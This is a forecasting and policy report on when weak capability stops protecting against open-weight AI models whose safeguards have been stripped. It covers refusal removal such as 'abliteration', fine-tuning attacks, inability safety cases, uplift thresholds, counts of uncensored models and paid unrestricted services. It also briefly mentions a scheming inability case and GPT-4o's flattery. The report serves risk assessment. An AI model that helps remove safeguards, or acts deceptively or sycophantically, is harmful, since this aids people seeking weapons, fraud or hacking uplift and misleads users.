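# Forecasting when weak capability stops protecting against AI models without safeguards

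## How weak capability came to serve as a safeguard

An unguarded AI model does not refuse harmful requests and runs without filters or monitoring. Anyone with a suitable computer can download one, and others can rent access. Most of these models began as ordinary releases from well-known developers, and other people then removed the refusals. So far they seem to have added little to the gravest harms, such as biological weapons, mainly because they have not been capable enough to help much. The protection this weakness provides will end at different times for different harms.

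### Weights and downloads

A language model is mostly a very large collection of numbers. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science written for governments, calls them parameters and defines them as numerical components, such as weights, that a model learns from data during training and that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. People in the field usually call them "the weights". To run the model, a computer loads these numbers from a file and does arithmetic with them on the user's text, so anyone who has the file has the model.

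The developer of a closed model keeps that file on its own computers, and users send text in and get text back. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone can download, run, modify and copy it. ("Open source" is a stricter term that also covers things like the training data and code.) The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models, and in recent years these have been closed. There are still good reasons to publish weights, because organisations can then keep sensitive data on their own machines and outsiders can study the model directly, as safety researchers did after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

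### One request, two routes

Suppose someone asks a commercial AI service with safeguards why bleach should never be mixed with other household cleaners. The user signs in first, so the provider knows which account is asking. A filter then checks the question for signs of dangerous use. The question mentions toxic chemistry but is plainly about safety, so the filter passes it to the model. The developer has trained the model to decline certain requests, but not this kind, so the model explains the danger. A second filter may check the answer. The provider can also keep a record and close the account if the user later sends a series of more worrying questions.

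Now the user types the same question into an open-weight model at home. There is no account or filter, and nobody else sees the question. The model still has its training to decline requests, because that training is part of the weights, but again the question doesn't trigger a refusal. The answer is much the same, and it would be even if somebody had removed the model's refusals. For most of what people ask, guarded and unguarded models are hard to tell apart.

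Only some of a model's safeguards against harmful requests come with its weights. Refusal training does, because it is stored in them, but system-level safeguards (filters, monitoring and account bans) work only while a provider controls access. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say that publishing filters alongside the weights is well worth doing, but that these filters are trivial for a user to disable. They are not much more hopeful about refusal training. They write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough further training on enough data, so the most a developer can aim for is to make this onerous.

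Commercial developers know that each of these layers sometimes fails. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), they combine safeguards in training, deployment and post-deployment monitoring so that one failure does less damage. This approach is called defence-in-depth, and an unguarded model has none of its layers.

### The argument that is left

Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, distinguishes capability from disposition in CTC at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026). A model's capability limits how much help it could give, and its disposition determines how much of that help it actually gives. His organisation put requests for help with terrorism to 27 models and graded nearly 2,500 responses, of which 57 percent were full refusals. Third parties had deliberately removed the safety training from two of the models, and these complied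 with 89 and 100 percent of requests. That result is what one would expect, though two models is a tiny sample.

However, a model that complies with a request can still give a wrong answer. As Hadley puts it, confident nonsense carries no uplift, meaning that it leaves the person no better placed than other sources would. Anyone who is relaxed about models without safeguards is therefore assuming, usually without saying so, roughly that the models will answer anything but are too limited in knowledge and ability for the answers to matter.

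AI safety researchers have a formal version of this argument. A safety case is a structured argument, borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a given setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could use into four families. The simplest is the inability argument, which claims that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting. This claim has to hold even if the developer open-sourced the model and removed every restriction, which is roughly the condition an unguarded model is already in.

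To make the argument properly, a developer has to establish several things in turn:

1. A red team (people who play the attacker) works out how someone could use the unrestricted model to cause the harm.
2. The red team designs proxy tasks, safe stand-ins chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real plan. One illustrative task is scoring above 50 percent on a set of questions related to bioweapons.
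3. The model fails these tasks even after testers have fine-tuned it, that is, trained it further, specifically to pass them.
4. The fine-tuning really does bring out what the model can do, so that failure means inability and not a poor test.
5. The model will go on failing as people modify it after release.
6. The red team is about as good at finding harmful strategies as the people who would misuse the model.

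The last four create the difficulty. One demonstration is enough to show that a model can do something, but showing that it cannot requires ruling out that it would succeed with better prompts, training data or scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools or lets it work in steps. Clymer and colleagues note that such advances have already made models much more capable. They propose a margin of safety, in which the model should also fail much easier versions of the task. They give GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, as an example of a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but even there they find it difficult to rule out that later scaffolding could make it dangerous.

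They rate the argument as strong when a model's abilities are well below the danger threshold, but they rate its scalability as weak, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes a similar point about testing. As a model's scores approach the threshold, confidence in the argument should fall, because it becomes less clear how well the tests match real ability.

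### Who makes the case for a modified model

Developers usually leave the inability argument unstated. The institute points out that they rely on it implicitly whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe. Occasionally a developer writes it out, as Google DeepMind did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found the case unusually explicit by the standards of the field. But Gemini 2.5 Pro is a closed model, and a company is responsible for it. Someone who removes the refusals from an open-weight model and uploads the result has no comparable reason to commission a red team.

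That leaves the original developer, who could test a stripped version before publishing the weights. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reviewed public disclosures and found no sign that open-weight developers were testing comprehensively for the risks that remain once safeguards are removed. A year later Hadley knew of no major open-weight release that had come with a published test of stripping its own guardrails. This seems slightly too harsh on OpenAI, which fine-tuned a copy of its open-weight model gpt-oss to perform malicious tasks before releasing the model in 2025, and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than others already available. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, describes this test but adds that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. OpenAI's conclusion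 was also relative to the other models available that summer, so it does not show that gpt-oss was harmless.

There is some confusion about what counts as inability. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) groups two claims under one heading: that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used", and that its training makes it refuse disallowed instructions. The developer of a closed model can rely on both claims, but once the weights are public, the second offers little assurance and the developer has to rely on the first.

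At least one open-weight developer, Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, now accepts this in principle. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, calls on developers to judge a model by the most that a well-resourced outsider could extract from its weights, and to release it without restrictions only if the risk also stays acceptable for "uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned variants". That year, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Researchers at Anthropic, a competitor, still judged afterwards that the model had been released "without meaningful safeguards".

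### A protection without an owner

Nobody maintains weak capability as a safeguard the way a team maintains a filter. When someone finds a way around a filter, the team can see the failure in its records and write a fix. Weak capability is a by-product of the state of the technology. AI developers spend enormous sums on getting rid of it, and no log entry shows when it stops working as a safeguard.

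Governments have relied on weak capability as a safeguard, at least in part. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and advised the government to build the capacity to monitor the models and to act as they improved. This position was sensible in 2024, but it was a judgement about the models of the time, and each stronger open-weight release is a reason to reconsider it. Hadley reports that people have stripped the guardrails from large open-weight systems within days of release, so the best unguarded model tends to improve soon after the best open-weight model does.

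Developers cannot recall an open-weight model once others have downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the company's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. If OpenAI stopped offering that model, every existing copy would still work.

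Irreversibility also undermines a standard fix for the inability argument. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a developer unsure about future scaffolding could monitor progress in scaffolding and withdraw the model if it became dangerous, but they note that this works only if the weights are secure. An open-weight model therefore needs a wide enough safety margin at release to cover whatever people later learn to do with it.

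Tse and colleagues argue that a model's danger depends partly on a society's defences, so the same model can be too dangerous for one society and tolerable for a better prepared one. Defenders can download open-weight models too. But better defences postpone the date when weak capability stops being a safeguard only if they improve faster than the models do.

### Home computers, rented servers and hosted services

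An unguarded model's capability depends a good deal on where it runs. Small models, with up to roughly 40 billion parameters, fit on a single consumer graphics card. They are the weakest kind. They are also the most private, because once a user has downloaded one, no company can see what the user asks or cut off access.

The largest open-weight models are too big to run on a home computer. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about seventy times as many. A user can run it on rented servers, but this takes money and engineering skill and makes the user a customer of the server provider. For this reason, Tse and colleagues think the misuse risk from these models is concentrated among well-resourced actors.

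A hosted service removes much of that barrier, because a business runs the model on its own computers and sells access to customers, who need only an account. Hadley calls the size of a model "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", one that falls as soon as somebody with the means decides to serve the model. Unlike with home copies, the operator of a hosted service could screen its customers and the authorities could shut the service down, but another operator could still serve the same weights.

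### Why there is no single date

Weak capability stops protecting against a given harm once some available model without safeguards gives real help towards it. This report calls that moment the lapse. The AI Security Institute breaks risk down into combinations of an actor, a type of harm and a target, such as a non-expert who uses a model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Changing any part of the combination changes how capable the model has to be. The institute uses these differences to save effort, since a model that fails at the easiest harmful task will very probably fail at the harder ones. The same reasoning implies that the lapse comes first for the easiest harms.

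Weak capability has already stopped protecting against one kind of misuse. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. In this case the model's output is itself the harm, and the user needs no further skill. Biological weapons are close to the opposite case, because someone still has to obtain materials and succeed in a laboratory, whatever the model explains. Hacking falls somewhere between, since a model that can operate a computer can do much of the work itself.

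The actor matters as much as the harm. A professional team can run the largest models, so it gets new capability early, but it already knows most of what a mediocre model could tell it. An untrained person has more to learn from the same model, but needs it to supply nearly every step and catch mistakes, and may have only a home computer or a subscription to a hosted service. Which of the two gets real help first probably varies from harm to harm, so a forecast of the date has to specify both the harm and the actor.

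## Defining the event to be forecast

Naming a harm and an actor does not yet make a question that anyone can answer. A forecaster also has to say which unguarded models count, what the actor would have used instead, how much help is enough and what evidence will settle the matter. With a deadline added, the question looks roughly like this:

> By a given date, will a given kind of evidence show that an available model without safeguards helps a given kind of person towards a given harm by at least a stated amount more than that person's other means do?

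The answer to that is yes or no, and people who disagreed beforehand can agree afterwards about who was right.

### The harm and the person

"Hacking" is too broad a harm to forecast. Finding an unknown flaw in a program is a different task from writing malicious software, and a model may be much better at one than the other. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) complain that researchers often lump such threats together. Their analysis covers the automated search for software flaws and leaves malware to be analyzed separately.

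The forecaster also has to choose which stage of harm counts as the event. A sound plan for a biological weapon, a working sample and an attack are separate stages, and a model could help with the plan years before it helps anyone succeed in a laboratory. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has a threshold called CB-1 that covers people who "create/obtain and deploy" chemical or biological weapons of known types. But the tests in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's published report on testing the model, mostly grade plans and answers.

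"Novice" also has more than one meaning. Fortune (2025), reporting on OpenAI's worries about "novice uplift", uses it for people with little or no scientific expertise, while CB-1 covers people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree. The difference matters because models make mistakes. When Anthropic had people try to misuse Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge its advice caught more of its errors, and the others carried the errors forward. A question should therefore state the person's training. It should also state a budget of money and time, which largely determines which models the person can run.

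### Which unguarded models count

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's account of its gpt-oss test, distinguishes two ways an attacker can modify a model. Anti-refusal training only stops the model from refusing requests. Domain-specific capability training teaches it more about a dangerous field and requires a more sophisticated actor. For a forecast about novices, it seems reasonable to count a model with this second kind of training only if someone has already published it or sells access to it.

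The word "available" also needs defining, because the most capable unguarded models are inside AI companies. Testers need versions that don't refuse so that they can measure capability rather than refusals. Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, with its harmlessness safeguards removed, for much of its biology testing. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside assessment that included a "railfree" variant of OpenAI's model, with no biological safeguards in the model or around it. The public can't get either version. A question about "an unguarded model" that doesn't specify access could resolve yes because of a model that never left the company. The question should specify a model that anyone can download, or rent below a stated price, on the relevant date, and should state whether stolen weights and tricked commercial chatbots count.

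### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

The baseline is whatever the person would use without the unguarded model. Kapoor and colleagues built their framework around this comparison, defining marginal risk as the extent to which open-weight models increase the risk to society from deliberate misuse, beyond the risk from closed models or older technology such as web search. A language model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but so can the internet, so an accurate answer alone is little evidence of marginal risk.

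Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, then works out how much of the risk already exists and what defences society already has. The analyst then gathers evidence of what open-weight models add to the risk, assesses how easily new defences could deal with that addition, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, they found six of the analyses incomplete. They say this does not make those studies wrong, only that the studies do not show an increased risk on their own. They also think the argument over open models was so bad-tempered because people were assessing different parts of the problem under different assumptions.

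They reached opposite conclusions in two of their worked cases. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk low in early 2024, since attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same ones. For sexual images of real people made without consent, they judged it considerable. Photoshop had made such images possible for decades, but a fine-tuned image model let people with no skill make them of a specific person. So knowing that a harm was already possible doesn't help much in judging marginal risk, and the analysis also has to consider how much easier the model makes the harm to cause.

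Marginal risk is a wider idea than the lapse, because it takes in society's defences. The lapse depends only on uplift, which in the simplest case is a subtraction:

uplift = (chance of success with the model) − (chance of success with the baseline alone)

The second term causes much of the trouble. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain kind of person succeeds at some harmful task 5 percent of the time with textbooks and a search engine, 12 percent with last year's best unguarded model and 19 percent with this year's. This year's model then gives 14 points of uplift over textbooks and search, but only 7 over last year's model. A forecaster who requires 10 points would say that the protection has ended if they use the first comparison and that it holds if they use the second. If models keep improving by 7 points a year, a forecaster who compares each model with the previous year's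 will keep saying that the protection holds until nearly everyone succeeds.

The baseline rises as models improve, because each new model adds to what people can already use and the next one is compared with a stronger alternative. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss used this kind of moving baseline. Such a baseline is sensible for deciding whether one more release makes things worse, but it can't show whether weak capability still protects anyone.

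For that purpose the baseline has to stay fixed, and the cleanest choice is one without language models. The protections Anthropic introduced in 2025 target help that is "additive to what is already possible without large language models". OpenAI used the internet as the baseline in an early study of biological threats with 100 participants. But hardly anyone now works without a chatbot, so for many actors a chatbot with safeguards is the more realistic baseline. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, because their safeguards sometimes fail. If a chatbot with safeguards already gives most of the help, an unguarded model will show little uplift over it, but that would not mean the risk is low.

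### How much help, and who says so

Nearly any competent model saves a would-be wrongdoer a little time, so the question needs to set a minimum level of uplift. Anthropic has experts rate uplift from 0 to 4. A model scores 0 if it adds nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, 2 if it saves an expert meaningful time, 3 if using it is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 if it provides the rare insights of a world-leading expert. The biology experts' median rating for Mythos 5.1 was 2. Two of the chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. A question that uses such a scale has to specify whose ratings count and whether it takes the median or the highest.

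Different measures can also support different conclusions. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. That is a big jump in time saved, but no team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

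Exam scores are easy to collect and come out with nearly every release, but they do not settle whether the event has happened. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a test of virology questions with images, where experts averaged 0.221, and it passed Anthropic's threshold on two long virology tasks. From this and the rest of its testing, Anthropic concluded only that the model's capabilities "may cross" CB-1. Trials that compare people working with and without a model measure something closer to the event.

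A forecaster could instead define the event as an attack. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur. Predictions like these are useful because investigators and courts will probably establish what happened. They are less useful for estimating when weak capability stopped protecting, because a model without safeguards could be capable of helping with an attack for years before anyone with the intent used it.

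### Developers' thresholds as stand-ins

Because direct evidence is scarce, forecasters often borrow a threshold that a developer has already published. Such a threshold specifies a harm, an actor and roughly how much the model must help. The developer also tests versions of its model without refusals, so the result suggests what an equally capable model without safeguards could do. A forecaster can estimate when weak capability will stop protecting against such models by taking the date when a closed frontier model crosses the threshold and adding the time that available models without safeguards take to catch up.

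Anthropic's policy originally set capability levels and named the safeguards each one required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and that Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under the third level, ASL-3, whose rules on use targeted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not found that the model needed ASL-3, but the policy required the stricter level whenever the company could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, and also let it err on the side of caution. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if later tests showed that Opus 4 fell short of the threshold.

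The April version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) simplified the company's scheme to two capability levels, High and Critical. In June 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected upcoming models to reach High in biology, and said part of the danger was that they could help people with minimal expertise recreate known threats. It first applied High in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, as a precaution.

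By late 2026 the leading closed models sit above the lower biology thresholds and below the upper ones, at least as their developers treat them:

| Threshold | What it covers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significant help to people with basic technical training towards known types of weapon | Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having this capability |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons | Anthropic judges that Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 do not reach it |
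| OpenAI, High in biology and chemistry | Includes help to novices | OpenAI applies it to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |
| OpenAI, Critical in biology and chemistry | The level above High | OpenAI has not applied it to GPT-6.2 |

The judgement on Opus 5.5 comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, which found it only modestly different from Mythos 5.1 and limited by several of the same weaknesses. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic about Mythos 5.2 but asks what number would have changed the company's mind. His complaint is fair, because the threshold is supposed to be testable. The OpenAI ratings come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of tests for High and Critical capability in biology.

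Developers can also rewrite a threshold while a forecast is running. According to its version history, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons on 26 May 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the old wording covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, while the new wording covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, calls the new version strictly harder to pass, which seems right. The next month Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold, CB-2, but said that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That seems to meet the old wording. A question written in April about whether Anthropic would declare the threshold crossed by December would therefore have changed meaning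 in May. Copying the threshold's exact wording and version into the question avoids this problem.

### Why a precaution is weaker evidence

A precautionary trigger means that a company could not rule out uplift, whereas shown uplift means that it occurred, at least in a trial. Suppose a company adds safeguards as soon as it sees a one-in-five chance that a model has crossed the threshold. If its estimates are good, the model will not have crossed the threshold in four cases out of five, and the trigger date will be too early to use as the date of crossing.

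The doubt may not clear up later, either. More than a year after Opus 4, with much stronger models, Anthropic still wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes CB-1, and described its earlier models as "conservatively treated" as having the capability. It also says that it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold once the matching safeguards are in place. That makes sense for the company, which then has little reason to settle the question, but a forecaster still needs to know whether the model crossed the threshold.

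The May 2025 trigger can still be used as an early estimate in a calculation, provided the result is treated as equally uncertain. Some ratings have firmer support. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system during expert-led testing, and built working exploits for them. This shows capability directly, but it doesn't measure how much better a semi-skilled person would do with the model.

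### A single date or a gradual decline

There is a good case that the protection lapses gradually, rather than at a single moment as assumed so far. Recent biology results have risen slowly. Mowshowitz sums up Mythos 5.2 with "The frog continues to boil", and SecureBio found mixed changes in GPT-6.2 Astra and no distinct step change. Anthropic has also acted between its thresholds, restricting some dual-use biology research on Mythos 5.1 even though it judged the model to be below CB-2. On this view, each release weakens the protection a little, for some people before others, and any date for the lapse depends on the cutoff chosen.

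One argument for forecasting a date is that unguarded models arrive when a developer publishes the weights, so the capability available to the public can jump that day even if the frontier has moved smoothly. Long tasks may also produce steep changes. If a task has ten steps and a person gets each one right 80 percent of the time, independently, the task succeeds about 11 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step it succeeds 35 percent of the time, and at 95 percent about 60. In real projects people can retry a failed step, but modest progress on each step can still make a task that usually fails likely to succeed. Mowshowitz expects somebody to notice a step change at some point and doubts that present tests will catch it in advance.

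Dates are also useful in practice, because governments and companies have to decide when to have defences ready, and nobody can score a forecast that things will get gradually worse. The decline is probably gradual for most harms, so it makes sense to ask for several dates, such as when uplift will reach 5 points, then 10, then 20. The spacing of the answers shows how sudden the forecaster expects the decline to be, from nearly abrupt if they all fall within a year to gradual if they are spread over a decade.

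### Three questions that can be settled

The numbers in these examples are illustrative, and a forecaster could defend others.

*Novice biology.*

> By 31 December 2028, will a published randomised trial find that access to an unguarded AI model raises the rate at which novices complete a harmless stand-in for producing a known pathogen by at least 10 percentage points? The novices must have at most an undergraduate science degree and no laboratory experience. One group has a total budget of $1,000 and an unguarded model that anyone can download or rent. The comparison group is similar and has the same budget, textbooks and search engines, but no language model.

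*Semi-skilled hacking.*

> By 31 December 2027, will a government AI or cybersecurity institute publish a test in which IT workers with no training in attacking systems, given $5,000 and one week, break into a practice company network at least twice as often with an open-weight model without safeguards as similar workers do with a chatbot with safeguards and free security tools?

*Fraud at scale.*

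> By 30 June 2028, will a court judgment or official police report in the US, the UK or the EU find that a group used a model without safeguards to run the conversations in a fraud with at least 1,000 paying victims in one year? The judgment or report must also find that the group had at most five members, none of them a professional programmer, and spent under $10,000 on the model. The baseline for a group that size working without a language model is 100 paying victims a year.

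The baselines differ on purpose. The biology baseline excludes language models because the question is meant to test whether the old protection still exists. The hacking question is meant to measure what a person gains by using a model without safeguards when commercial chatbots are easily available. For fraud, the forecaster has to set the figure of 100 in advance from older cases, and the question uses real victims instead of a trial because there will probably be plenty of cases to examine.

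Suppose a looser question is posed in January 2026: "Will uncensored AI be able to help amateurs make bioweapons by the end of the year?" Maria says yes and Tom says no. In December Maria points out that Anthropic treats its recent models as having CB-1 capabilities, that OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 as High, and that testers have used versions of such models that don't refuse requests. Tom replies that the public can't get those versions, that treating a model as having a capability is not a finding that it does, and that nobody has shown an amateur making anything. Both are right, because they read the question differently. Maria took "uncensored AI" to include models inside companies and "help" to include good advice. Tom took them to mean models the public can get and help that leads to a weapon. Both readings are reasonable, and the wording gives no way to choose between them.

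If they had used the novice biology question, with the deadline moved to the end of 2026, none of Maria's evidence would have counted. Only a published trial with the stated result would count, and without one Tom would win. His win might not mean much, though, because the question also resolves no if nobody runs the trial. To cover that case, they could add a conditional question about whether such a trial, if it takes place, will find a gain of at least 10 points. If no trial takes place, they would not score that question.

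## Counting unguarded models and the services that run them

The novice in the biology question has $1,000 and may use any unguarded model that the public can download or rent. To answer the question, a forecaster has to know which of those models is the most capable on the relevant date. The average model hardly matters, because a sensible wrongdoer who can get ten thousand weak models and one strong one will pick the strong one, and adding another thousand weak models wouldn't change that choice.

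To find the most capable unguarded model that a person could use on a given budget, a forecaster can go down a list of open-weight models, starting with the most capable, and stop at the first with a working unguarded copy that the person could afford to run or rent. Counting all the unguarded models is still useful, because it shows how likely somebody is to remove the safeguards from the next model and how well other copies survive when a platform deletes one.

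### How many there are

Most of the counts cover Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". Abliteration is a way of editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports over 6,000 abliterated models alone in May, up from about 600 in 2024. Some of that increase probably comes from people switching to abliteration from older methods.

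Counting tags is the quickest method, but two studies went beyond it. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched model names, tags and descriptions for eighteen terms that publishers use for models without safeguards, then excluded image generators, speech systems and the like. On 9 September 2025 this left 8,608 repositories (pages of files from one publisher, usually for a single model). The most common size was about 8 billion parameters, in files of about 16 gigabytes, which fit on a mid-range graphics card. The typical unguarded model of 2025 could therefore easily run on a home computer, but was far less capable than the best open-weight models.

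Sokhansanj also found 43.1 million downloads, of which five accounts had about 60 percent. For comparison, one popular small model with its safeguards intact had 38.4 million downloads. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than users. Somebody who starts a fresh rented server each morning downloads the model each time, while a hosted service may download it once and serve thousands of customers. Download figures were also missing for almost a tenth of the repositories.

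The fullest count comes from an AI security company. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. The company searched for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific publishers had uploaded. This produced 17,727 candidates. An AI model then sorted them and rejected 30 percent as false positives, leaving 12,360 repositories:

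| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original models with refusals removed | 3,471 |
| Repackaged copies of such models | 8,164 |
| Merges of several models | 547 |
| Datasets for removing safeguards | 178 |

The July 2026 figure of 6,500 is smaller than this earlier one because searching by tag finds fewer models than a wide search does. Growth rates are only meaningful when the counts come from a single method. Putting the published counts on one graph would wrongly suggest that the supply had halved in four months. By 10a Labs' method, publishers produced about 89 originals a month until a tool that automates the work came out in November 2025, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months.

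### What labels miss and what they count twice

Much of the total is repetition. Other people repackaged each original an average of 2.4 times, usually by compressing it (storing its numbers less precisely to save memory) or converting it to another file format. One publisher's 192 originals led to roughly 1,800 copies. Even the count of 3,471 originals overstates the variety, since several people may remove the safeguards from the same base model, the ordinary release they start from.

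Some labelled models may still have safeguards. One of Sokhansanj's search terms was "roleplay", which a publisher could easily use for a model that still refuses some requests, and the study had no sorting step like the one that removed 30 percent of 10a Labs' candidates. That sorting may contain errors too, because an AI model did it and no human checked its decisions. When Sokhansanj tested 20 of the modified models, they complied with 74 percent of unsafe requests on average, against 19 percent for five ordinary models. The difference is large, but a model that its publisher labels "uncensored" still has to be tested to confirm that it is unguarded.

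Other unguarded models aren't labeled as such. Testing every model on Hugging Face would find them, but the site had about 700,000 language models by June 2024, and at ten minutes each, one computer would need more than 13 years just to install them. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) instead traced which models were built from which. A model's page often lists the model it came from and the data used to train it, even when it doesn't mention safeguards. If the original model was uncensored, or the training data was known to be harmful, the new model probably has no safeguards.

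Lin and colleagues started with 1,218 models they had already labelled as uncensored and 171 labelled datasets, then used a program to spread the labels through a network of 17,104 models. The program marked 11,598 as uncensored. They tested 84 of these at random and found no mistakes, which is consistent with an error rate of up to about 3.5 percent. This suggests that most of the marked models are uncensored, but it doesn't show how many the program missed.

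Their total is also high because they use a broader definition, which includes models that nobody trained to refuse, such as an early Mistral model with over 19 million downloads. The broader definition seems right for a forecast, because it makes no difference to the user whether somebody removed a model's refusals or the developer never added any.

None of these counts is complete. 10a Labs left out two Chinese hosting sites, private repositories and models that people run on their own servers, and Lin and colleagues found that a third of their models had spread to five other platforms. For a forecast, missing a model is worse than counting one twice, because only a missed model could change which one is best. Missed models matter less when the actor is a novice, because a model that specialists can't find with months of searching is not really available to somebody with a laptop and an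 undergraduate degree.

### Renting a model instead of running one

An 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes because each parameter normally needs two bytes. At that rate, Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, needs 5.6 terabytes. Compressing it to half a byte per parameter reduces this to 1.4 terabytes, which would still fill the memory of nearly sixty 24-gigabyte graphics cards.

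A hosted service needs the same hardware, but many customers can share it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that servers big enough for a very large model cost $40 an hour to rent. One person who keeps them running all month pays about $29,000. A business can cover that bill with about 1,500 subscribers paying $20 a month, provided each uses the model for only a small part of the day, as most people do.

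Services of this kind now operate openly. Abliteration, a Palo Alto startup named after the technique, launched its main model on 31 August 2026 (Wright, 2026, *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*). The model is a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards. The company added a cheaper model on 23 October (Wright, 2026, *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its 'Unrestricted AI'*). The subscription price in the table below comes from *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026).

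Others sell to criminals. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, reports that on 24 August researchers at the security company Sophos found a hacking forum advertisement for a subscription called Luciferus. The seller claimed to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos couldn't confirm this and suspects, with low confidence, that the service runs on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. 10a Labs also describes a general AI marketplace that sells mainstream models and several uncensored ones, including one it paid a well-known hobbyist to make.

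| Service | Base model | Price | Stated customers or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abliteration, main model | GLM-5.3 | $20 a month for a subscription to the service | Offensive security work and testing of AI agents |
| Abliteration, cheaper model | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Less than the main model | "Product owners and defenders" |
| Luciferus | Unknown, possibly Qwen | $35 to $75 a month on the forum, $22 to $47.14 on its own website | People who would otherwise try to trick ChatGPT or Claude |
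| General AI marketplace | Mistral Small, for the commissioned model | $0.20 per million tokens (word fragments) of input | Software developers |

At $20 a month, the novice's $1,000 would pay for more than four years of Abliteration's service. With that budget, the size of a model is no longer an obstacle if somebody is willing to host it.

Price is a poor guide to capability in this market. Luciferus can cost nearly four times as much as Abliteration, and its buyers don't know what they are getting. Sophos warns that supposedly proprietary models are often adapted open-source models, or just ordinary models with special instructions. The forecaster should try to identify the base model and judge the service by that model.

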